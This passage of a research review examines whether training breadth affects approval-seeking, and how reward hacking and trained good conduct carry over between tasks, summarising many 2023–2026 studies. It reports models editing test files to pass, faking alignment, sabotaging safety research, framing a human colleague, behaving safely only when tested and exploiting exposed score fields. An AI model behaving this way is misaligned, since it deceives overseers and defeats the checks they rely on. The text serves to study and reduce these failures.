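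The o3 study also varied the amount of training, since it compared an early and a late checkpoint from the same run. Redwood Research's models had extra training on a single kind of task.

Højmark and colleagues, like Cotra, doubt that more varied tasks would reliably remove approval-seeking. None of these experiments tests that view or the opposite prediction, that variety would help a model learn the intended goal.

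### An experiment that varies breadth alone

To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would start several models from the same checkpoint and give them equal amounts of training on different sets of tasks. They would train eight narrow models on one subject each and one broad model on all eight, so that the narrow models together covered the same subjects in the same proportions as the broad one. Comparing the broad model only with one trained on mathematics would not be enough, because any difference might come from one of the other seven subjects and not from the mixture.

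The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Model | Subjects | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (eight models) | 1 each | 800 each | 400 | 320,000 each |
| Broad | 8 | 800 | 400 | 320,000 |
| Broad, few tasks | 8 | 80 | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| Broad, long training | 8 | 800 | 4,000 | 3,200,000 |

The effect of spreading the same number of tasks over more subjects would be

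$$B=\Delta_{\text{broad}}-\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\Delta_k$$

where Δ is the log-odds gap between the grader and users, and Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the gap for the model trained only on subject *k*. If the broad model has a gap of 1.5 and the narrow models average 0.9, spreading the tasks has moved the model 0.6 towards the grader. A negative *B* would mean that it has moved the model towards users.

The other two models help separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of the amount of training. The broad model has ten times as many tasks as the few-task model but the same total training, so it gets a tenth of the training on each task. The model with long training also has ten times as many tasks, but it gets as much training on each as the few-task model does, and so ten times as much in total. If the grader gap is larger only in the model with long training, the cause is probably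 the amount of training and not the number of tasks.

Graders would have to be equally accurate in every subject, since their errors can favour approval-seeking regardless of breadth. The tasks should be about equally hard for the starting model, and the prompts should hint equally strongly that a test is coming. Quotation marks in code would no longer work as the neutral choice, because the researchers would need choices that arise in any subject, such as whether to write a numbered list or a paragraph. No training grader should reward either option.

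The final test would be most informative if it used a ninth subject that none of the models had trained on. Approval-seeking may appear mainly on tasks that resemble a model's training, and the broad model would have trained on all eight subjects while each narrow model had trained on one. Testing them on those eight subjects could make the broad model look more approval-seeking only because more of the test resembled its training.

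The researchers would also have to decide when to compare the models. In the earlier invented example with a hundred tasks, approval-seeking was still rare after a fixed amount of training, but dominated once the model scored well. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let them compare the models both after equal training and at equal scores.

Olmo 3 would be a natural starting model because its checkpoints are public. Given vigji's result, the researchers would also need to check their method by training another copy of the starting model to cheat on coding tests, as Redwood Research did with gpt-oss-120b. If the method didn't find a larger grader gap in that copy, finding no effect of breadth would mean very little.

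Chance could also affect the result, as it did in Geodesic's simulations, so the researchers could train each of the three eight-subject models three times. With the eight narrow models, the starting model and the cheating copy, they would then have 19 models to measure. Each would need 12 retrained copies to cover three neutral choices, two pairings (the grader with users, and a control) and two directions. That makes 228 copies in total, compared with 144 in the o3 study.

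Even that might not be enough to detect a small effect. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one of their measurements five times, the rates differed by up to six percentage points. The repeats, which used an earlier version of the procedure, shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably differ more. A rise of 53 points, like the one in gpt-oss-120b, would be obvious from a single pair of copies, but a five-point effect of breadth could easily be noise.

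## How learned cheating carries over from one task to another

When Redwood Research's two models learned to edit test files, their coding style also moved towards whatever they believed the grader liked. In other experiments, researchers look for this kind of transfer directly by rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks, then testing it on tasks where it hasn't practised cheating. A model that has learned only local heuristics should cheat only where those heuristics apply.

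*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, an early report, starts from the worry, shared by Cotra, that training on diverse environments could produce a general reward hacker. Reward hacking showed some transfer to unfamiliar environments in the experiments, but more extreme forms of transfer were rare. In an Anthropic experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), which Turner cites, Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function.

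Training a model on mild cheating can lead to worse cheating. Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which an assistant games its scoring, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models went on to game unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones. Some of the models, but not all, also misbehaved in other ways. In a similar experiment reported in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on harmless cheating later cheated in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. But these models learned from written examples, so the results don't show what a model learns from being rewarded for its own attempts.

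*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models by reinforcement learning in four kinds of flawed environment and let them discover the flaws. Models learned to act safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter an exposed score field. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed level or improved, so a developer monitoring performance could have missed the problem. The exploits transferred in "structured but limited ways". Other models acquired them by imitating a model that had them, and several exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them from reward rather than by imitation.

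### Three explanations for transfer

Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tests and then cheats on a bookkeeping exercise. It may have acquired a general aim of pleasing graders. It may instead have changed its internal picture of what kind of assistant it is, and now acts as a dishonest assistant would. Or it may have learned a skill that is useful in both subjects, such as spotting weak checks.

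These explanations predict different behavior. A model that aims to please graders should cheat wherever it expects cheating to score well, and behave normally where nothing seems to depend on a score. A model that sees itself as dishonest may lie or give harmful advice even when it has nothing to gain. If just the skill of finding loopholes has transferred, the model should find more of them when asked, but not look for them more often on its own. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

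### From coding tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the strongest transfer so far in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about some ways to make faulty code pass its tests, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where these methods worked, taken from Anthropic's production training.

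After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved differently on tests that had nothing to do with getting code to pass. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests.

When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave on unrelated prompts, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The Anthropic study later showed that rewarding a model for cheating could have a similar effect.

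MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. However, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. A developer who tested only the model's chat behavior would have thought the training had worked.

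Three other measures worked: preventing the cheating in the first place, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, which permits the exploit during training. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. The success of more diverse safety training is evidence that the range of situations in safety training matters, but it doesn't show whether the range of tasks on which the model learned to cheat matters too.

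### Weaker results in open models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce these results. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on difficult programming problems with three working exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the models had read about the exploits only in synthetic documents, and just the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat.

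The wider misconduct varied widely between tests. In the Olmo runs that relied on documents, the average rate of misaligned responses across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test, in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague to get a larger role for itself. One 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the general questions from Betley and colleagues.

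Some of the misalignment had causes other than learning to cheat. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misalignment rate before any reinforcement learning. One control model, trained on the same problems with the exploits disabled, also became slightly more misaligned. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got results closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment at about the level of models that had not learned to cheat. Rewarded cheating can therefore lead to emergent misalignment in models other than Anthropic's, but it doesn't do so reliably.

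Measurements of misalignment can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples. This was largely an effect of response length, and the recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate can therefore hide which kind of misbehavior carried over.

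### More kinds of exploit

Golechha and colleagues suspect that three exploits were too few for the model to learn a general tendency to seek reward, because with so little variety the simplest solution is to memorize each exploit. With many more exploits, a general tendency might become simpler than a separate trick for each one. They expect this tendency would also bring more emergent misalignment.

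Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding environments. They designed some of these so that no single exploit would always work, and they never told the models that exploits existed. Both models still learned to cheat, and they also cheated more than the original models on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test.

This transfer was strongest on programming tasks and on tasks where the scoring was fairly obvious. Elsewhere, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, for example, a model could look through the files, find the reward function and exploit it. The models rarely looked, but they succeeded when they did.

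A strong general aim of earning reward should have produced more even gains. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. In the contrastive measurements, though, Redwood Research's cheating versions of the same two models did respond more to the grader's preferences, especially the gpt-oss-120b version. A model may therefore follow preferences it already knows without working hard to discover others.

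Some evidence suggests that models learn about the score itself. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that training on an exploitable score strengthened the model's internalization of that score before visible cheating appeared. Across checkpoints, a measure of this internalization on the training tasks also correlated with misalignment outside those tasks. These results fit the explanation that models learn to please a grader, although a model can learn what a score measures without adopting the score as a general goal.

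Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. Scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests were close to zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed before training too. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead. According to a comment on the post, several unpublished attempts to produce it with reinforcement learning had also failed, so the published studies may make it look more common than it is.

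More varied exploits therefore did not lead to more misconduct, contrary to what Golechha and colleagues expected. Yudelson and Ivanov consider whether variety might instead reduce misconduct, because a model that learns a few exploits might develop a single identity as a cheat, while one that learns many might treat them as separate tools. They doubt this explains their result, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as diverse as theirs and still produced strong misalignment. The studies also differ in their models, training algorithms and prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of variety.

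### Changing what the cheating means

If cheating leads to wider misconduct by changing the model's self-image, the effect should depend on whether the model treats cheating as wrong. Inoculation prompting tests this by leaving the exploit in place but telling the model that it may use it. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it has less reason to learn that it is a dishonest assistant. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced the method in separate 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

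MacDiarmid and colleagues found large reductions in wider misconduct, as did Jose and Stastny, which supports this explanation. If the misconduct came only from skill at cheating, permission to cheat should not have reduced it. But the results do not rule out that models learn to aim at pleasing graders, because inoculation prompting also reduces the pressure to seek approval.

A second experiment by Jose and Stastny separates these explanations better. They trained a model on synthetic documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views, then rewarded it for cheating. The model came to express those views. A change in what kind of assistant the model takes itself to be would explain this, but greater skill at cheating or a stronger wish to please graders would not.

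Jose and Stastny also tried to break the link between cheating and bad character, using about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses in their environments. The model said it agreed, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. The result also shows that a model's stated beliefs can fail to predict how later training will change it.

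OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the internals of GPT-4o models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. These models gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test. But on the same prompts, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active than in models trained without cheating. Artificially strengthening this feature in GPT-4o made the model more likely to sabotage oversight and invent facts. Training on reward hacking may therefore have shifted the models toward this persona, but too little to show in their answers.

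A model may also learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites evidence for this. Pretraining text includes many dishonest characters, so making a model more like one of them may take less change than teaching it exactly when to misbehave.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results count against this explanation, at least for their models. They tried the reverse of inoculation, telling a model in strong terms that cheating was a sign of misalignment while still rewarding the cheating. The model cheated less for a short time, then returned to its old rate, but it continued to show no wider misconduct.

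### How much an inoculation prompt protects

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which draw out more of the unwanted behaviour before training protect better against it afterwards. A simple version of the mathematics they sketch explains why:

$$\Delta T=k\,(T^{*}-T_s)$$

Here *T*\* is the rate of unwanted behaviour that training pushes towards, and *T<sub>s</sub>* is the rate that the inoculation prompt produces before training. A fraction *k* of the learned change carries over when the model is used without the prompt, and Δ*T* is the resulting rise in unwanted behaviour.

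Suppose, as an invented example, that training makes a model cheat every time under a given prompt, and that half of the increase carries over to its behaviour without the prompt. If the model initially cheats 10% of the time under a weak prompt, training adds 90 percentage points, and cheating without the prompt rises by 45 points. If a stronger prompt already makes it cheat 90% of the time, training adds only 10 points, and cheating without the prompt rises by five. Likewise, a prompt that already produces all of a skill developers want to teach would leave the model little to learn and carry over.

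Inoculation prompting seems to prevent wider misconduct better than it prevents cheating. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Without inoculation prompting, a model cheated 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training. With it, average rates were between 23% and 45%, depending on the system prompt, and varied considerably between runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also says the method only partially protects against reward hacking, and notes that Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

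### Skill without inclination

Some transfer looks like ordinary learning. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in regulations. Training on real historical rules led to better results on two sets of invented rules than training on those sets directly, by more than 15 percentage points at the best checkpoint. The historical rules had several interacting loopholes, and the model had to keep adapting as earlier ones closed. Practice on these harder and more varied cases apparently taught a more general skill. But the models were told to find loopholes, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would look for them unasked.

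EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured models' skill at finding exploits separately from their inclination to use them. Researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The models learned similar skills from the same examples, but only GPT-OSS became much more inclined to use them unprompted.

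A model's earlier training can affect both whether it learns to cheat and whether the cheating carries over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they could either find the answer or tamper with the files. Only two of eight models learned to tamper when reinforcement learning came first. The researchers then had the other models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% contained cheating. Several then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated in more than 96% of its final test answers. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks.

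The imitated examples also shaped how the models cheated. A model trained on these examples interfered with the check, while one that had learned from reward alone changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute. The researchers conclude that models learned a particular method from the examples as well as a tendency to cheat. This fits Geodesic's point that reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that starts out rare.

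### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Cheating can spread to a new task without any change to a model's parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of AI agents that could see one another's work. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Training had given all the agents the same tendencies, but what they had seen affected which ones appeared. Researchers who test for transfer therefore need to control the model's context as well as its training.

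Dubiński and colleagues found that training can teach a model to misbehave mainly in contexts that resemble its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. On standard test questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the coding data, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The prompt brought out harmful answers on subjects other than code too.

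Adding ordinary chat broadened the training content, but it hid the misalignment instead of removing it. A model can fit such mixed data by changing its behaviour in general or only where certain features appear. The helpful examples discourage the general change, but do much less to discourage a change tied to code. In another experiment, training on 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code greatly reduced misalignment. The rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate under ordinary prompts.

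Inoculation prompts can become cues of this kind. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, using a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character. Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the inoculated models' rate was close to 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the behavior.

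This does not mean that Anthropic's use of the method failed. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompts were weaker cues for misalignment when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning. In a test based on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 11.6% of that model's answers, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. Still, a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that their near-zero scores might have been higher with prompts resembling their training environments.

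### Several policies in one model

A model may therefore have no single goal that explains its behaviour everywhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of policies, each of which specifies how to behave in every kind of situation:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Here *π<sub>i</sub>*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that policy *i* gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that policy's share of the mixture. Training changes the shares by the same rule as in Geodesic's toy model, so the policies that earn the most reward come to dominate the mixture. The mixture then behaves like those policies on all other tasks too.

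Researchers taught a small model two policies, named Alice and Bob, for answering the same multiple-choice questions, which were labelled A or B at the top. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After supervised training on both policies, the model acted as each about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The model still had the ability to answer the questions it refused, because they were identical to the others apart from the label.

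They then used six labels and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% on those three and lowered it to zero on the others. We can also calculate what would happen with fewer labels in training. The results below assume that all the policies start with equal shares and that training continues until only the best remain.

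| Labels in training | Surviving policies | Chance that a survivor answers a given untrained label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% |

Here, broader training makes behaviour on the remaining tasks worse because every policy answers questions with exactly three of the six labels, so a policy that answers more of the training labels must answer fewer of the others. If the mixture also included a policy that answered all six, training on A, D and F would leave it tied with the policy that answers only those three. More questions with the same labels would not break the tie, but adding questions with any fourth label would favour the policy that answers all six.

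The same mechanism could explain why misconduct remained in Anthropic's agent tests after chat-based safety training. Training on chat rewards every policy that behaves well in conversation, including one that misbehaves when it has tools. More diverse safety training can include tasks on which those policies behave differently. But experiments with built-in policies cannot show that this mechanism explains Anthropic's result.

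Some gaps in the range of training tasks are harder to fill. In a final experiment, the researchers labelled questions by year and built three policies that answered questions only up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 moved the model mostly to the 2025 policy, and further training on questions from 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout, since none of the policies answered them. A developer who keeps adding recent tasks could face a similar problem, because each round of training might correct the model's behaviour only up to the present. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing clues about the date from prompts where possible.

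## How learned good conduct carries over from one task to another

If rewarding a model for cheating on coding tests can lead it to misbehave elsewhere, rewarding it for honesty in one subject might make it more honest in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues published the largest test of this idea so far, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in June 2026. They rewarded an OpenAI model for good conduct in realistic conversations, then measured its behaviour on more than 50 other tests.

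### Fifteen traits in twelve subjects

The researchers chose 15 traits they consider beneficial, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), planning for what could go wrong, and applying the same standards regardless of who benefits. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of 12 subjects, such as health, law, engineering or creative writing. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

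In one example, a user writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer clearly retracts the claim and doesn't invent another citation. In another example, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean changing their firmware while most of them are working. Under the criteria, the better answer is the least risky plan that could work.

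The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. They trained the baseline entirely on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and replaced 5% of that mixture with trait conversations for the other model. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the trait-trained model averaged 0.607.

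That gain shows only that the model learned what it was trained on. The 53 outside tests came from many developers, used other formats and graders, and covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice, among other things. The trait-trained model did better on 44, or 83%, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model did not become less capable, and its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

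Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that good conduct transfers because a model has general tendencies that affect its behavior on many kinds of task. They looked for these tendencies in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, but the average correlation was only 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after the researchers removed the effect of general ability. These models seem to have some general tendency, but most of the variation in their conduct is specific to particular tests.

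### One subject against twelve

For a third model, the 5% used for trait training consisted entirely of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points.

These totals are not directly comparable with the 12-subject model's 44 out of 53, because the 53 tests include health and mental health. But the paper gives figures for both models on three tests outside health. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points, and positive numbers mean better conduct.

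| Test | Trait training in 12 subjects | Trait training in health only |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | +21.8 | +26.4 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| General misalignment | +2.3 | +3.7 |

The 12-subject figures leave out prompts that either the baseline or the 12-subject model refused, while the health-only figures include every prompt. This difference matters little for the coding test, where both models refused less than 4% of the time, but more for the other two tests, where refusal rates ranged from 11% to 18%. The health-only model's gain on general misalignment was not statistically significant.

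There is no sign here that training a trait in 12 subjects made it transfer better than training it in one. In the regression experiments, by contrast, models trained on a narrow range of tasks failed outside it. One likely reason is that those models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned something about how an honest assistant behaves. A few health conversations may be enough to make the model act like one, just as examples of insecure code can make it act like a dishonest one.

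This comparison doesn't show that breadth is unimportant. Both models spent 95% of their training on the same standard mixture, so neither had narrow training overall. The health conversations also resembled OpenAI's usual health data, so the two runs may have differed in more than how many subjects they covered. Variety may also matter more for removing bad conduct than for teaching good conduct, since Yudelson and Ivanov list diverse safety training among the measures that worked after Anthropic's models had learned to cheat.

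Health may also be an unusually good subject for this purpose. Medical questions often require a model to admit uncertainty and consider harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues report in their own summary that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on alignment tests. A training run confined to music or mathematics would help show whether any subject would work.

The researchers also tried the reverse, removing health and science from the trait conversations. The resulting model still improved on health and mental-health tests. Trait training can therefore improve conduct in a subject without including examples from that subject.

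### The same conversations with a different reward

In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same trait conversations but scored its answers for general helpfulness and instruction following instead of for the traits. On ten representative tests, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline. The original trait rewards had produced significant gains on seven of the ten.

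The gains therefore depended on what the grader rewarded in the varied and difficult situations, and adding those situations was not enough by itself. This fits the earlier point that a task discourages a wrong goal only if pursuing that goal loses reward on the task. A grader that scores general helpfulness might give full marks to a confident answer about turmeric, in which case training would not discourage the model from overclaiming.

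Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Many of the extra refusals may have been appropriate, but a model can also raise its safety score by refusing more without becoming more honest in the answers it gives.

When the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 11 points on average. The training did carry over beyond the trained traits, but much less than this average suggests, because seven of the 20 tests measure those traits directly. The average gain was about 20 points on these seven tests and about six points on the other 13. There was practically no gain on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning.

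### Resistance to harmful prompts and harmful training

Good conduct is less useful if a single prompt can undo it. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether one could by instructing the model to play a particular character in five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Instructions | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
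| Give harmful mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful, helpful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions did much less damage to the trait-trained model than to the other model. The helpful instructions improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become worse at following prompts.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers. On a test of health advice, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.31 points, almost as much as the comparison model's 0.35. But the bad habit spread less beyond health in the trait-trained model, which lost 0.07 points on a set of general alignment questions, while the comparison model lost 0.46.

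The comparison model in this experiment had not been through reinforcement learning, so any long run of it might have made conduct harder to change, whatever it rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this. Repeating the fine-tuning on the baseline with standard training, and on the model rewarded for general helpfulness, would show how much of the protection came from the traits.

### A replication with open models

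OpenAI did not release its training data or environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic conversations. They trained each model for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts per model. They trained a small set of added parameters rather than all of the model's parameters.

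The replication worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Trait training improved the model's conduct in subjects left out of the training, raised its scores on alignment benchmarks, and made it more resistant to harmful personas in prompts, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's private data. But the results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest two main reasons. Their synthetic data may have been too poor to teach these models anything, and newer models may have had less room to improve. The second reason is plausible for Inkling 2 Small, which came out in November 2026. It has 594 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), whereas OpenAI gives 20.9 billion for GPT-OSS-20B. But size alone is a poor explanation for the Nemotron result. Judging by its name, that model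 has about 30 billion parameters and uses three billion at a time, compared with 3.6 billion for GPT-OSS-20B.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the models had little room to improve, their gains should be smallest on tests where they already scored well, and better data would not help much on those tests. If the data was the problem, using conversations written by a stronger model should restore the effect. Samyani and Jozdien have released their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can test these predictions.

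### What reward models learn to prefer

What a reward model learns can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. When it scores answers on those tasks, its learned preferences determine what the language model is rewarded for. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by training reward models on one kind of task and testing them on another, using 69 such pairs. Most of their results come from Meta's open model LLaMA-30B, which they trained to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction.

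Accuracy on the new task could mislead, because the new task might be harder, or the model might have done well on it without any training. The researchers therefore used two measures:

$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}$$

where *S* is the reward model's accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, and *T* is roughly the accuracy it can reach when trained on the new task itself. *Z* is the accuracy of the original language model when it picks whichever response it finds less surprising as text. The second measure therefore counts only what the training added.

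Some preferences seemed to transfer very well between subjects. A reward model trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, which was 87% of what it was capable of. But transfer depended on the starting subject. Clymer and colleagues listed 15 difficult pairs of subjects, chosen for variety and for poor transfer under ordinary fine-tuning. The list includes going from visual-pattern puzzles to US history, and from mathematics to judging which comments people found persuasive.

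Transfer between languages was mixed as well. The researchers trained a reward model on general instructions and exam questions, then tested it with Spanish in either the instructions or the responses. Judging Spanish responses was among the 15 difficult pairs, but judging responses to Spanish instructions was not. Clymer and colleagues also cite an earlier OpenAI finding that InstructGPT followed Spanish instructions well despite seeing very few during fine-tuning. A language model may therefore be able to work in a language that its reward model judges less reliably, and feedback training in that language would then teach it the reward model's mistakes.

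Reward models could be highly accurate in a new subject without having learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction. In one set of tests, the instruction mentioned a prize for disobeying it. A simplified example is an instruction to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, even though using capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that reflected common human misconceptions.

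Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour responses that a familiar kind of person on the internet might give. On ordinary tasks, a helpful person's answer usually follows the instruction, so judging responses by whether such a person might give them or by whether they follow the instruction produces the same score. The training data for the $100 test covered many subjects, but this didn't help, presumably because few examples would get different scores under the two standards. It is the same problem as the coin that was always at the end of the level, except that here it affects the reward model.

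The reward models' mistakes also resembled those of the original language model. Across the new tasks, LLaMA-30B's choices were right 66% of the time, but they matched the less surprising response 70% of the time. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from preferences already present before the training. On the 15 difficult pairs, ordinary fine-tuning achieved a differential elicitation of 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. The best alternative was to search for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates good responses from bad. This reached 12%, but was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs.

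Larger reward models transferred better between subjects and difficulty levels, but on average they did no better on tests designed to reveal wrong standards. Those models date from 2023 and had at most 30 billion parameters, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of current graders. The difference between the two kinds of test is more likely to persist in current graders, because using a larger model does not make the training examples any clearer about which standard to learn.

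Clymer and colleagues add that a reward model used for feedback training has to be right in the worst case, not just on average, because the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. Giving the grader a written standard can reduce the ambiguity. Jagadeesh and colleagues used separate written criteria for every conversation, which takes a lot of work and covers only situations someone has thought of.

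### One general principle or many specific ones

A single general principle would cover far more situations, if a grader could work out what it implies in each. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices instead of human judgements of which answers are harmful.

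For the specific version, Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles for each of five traits they wanted to discourage in the model: expressing a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication; taking risks; and insisting on its own identity. For the general version, they used principles that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They trained a 175-billion-parameter reward model on each set of principles.

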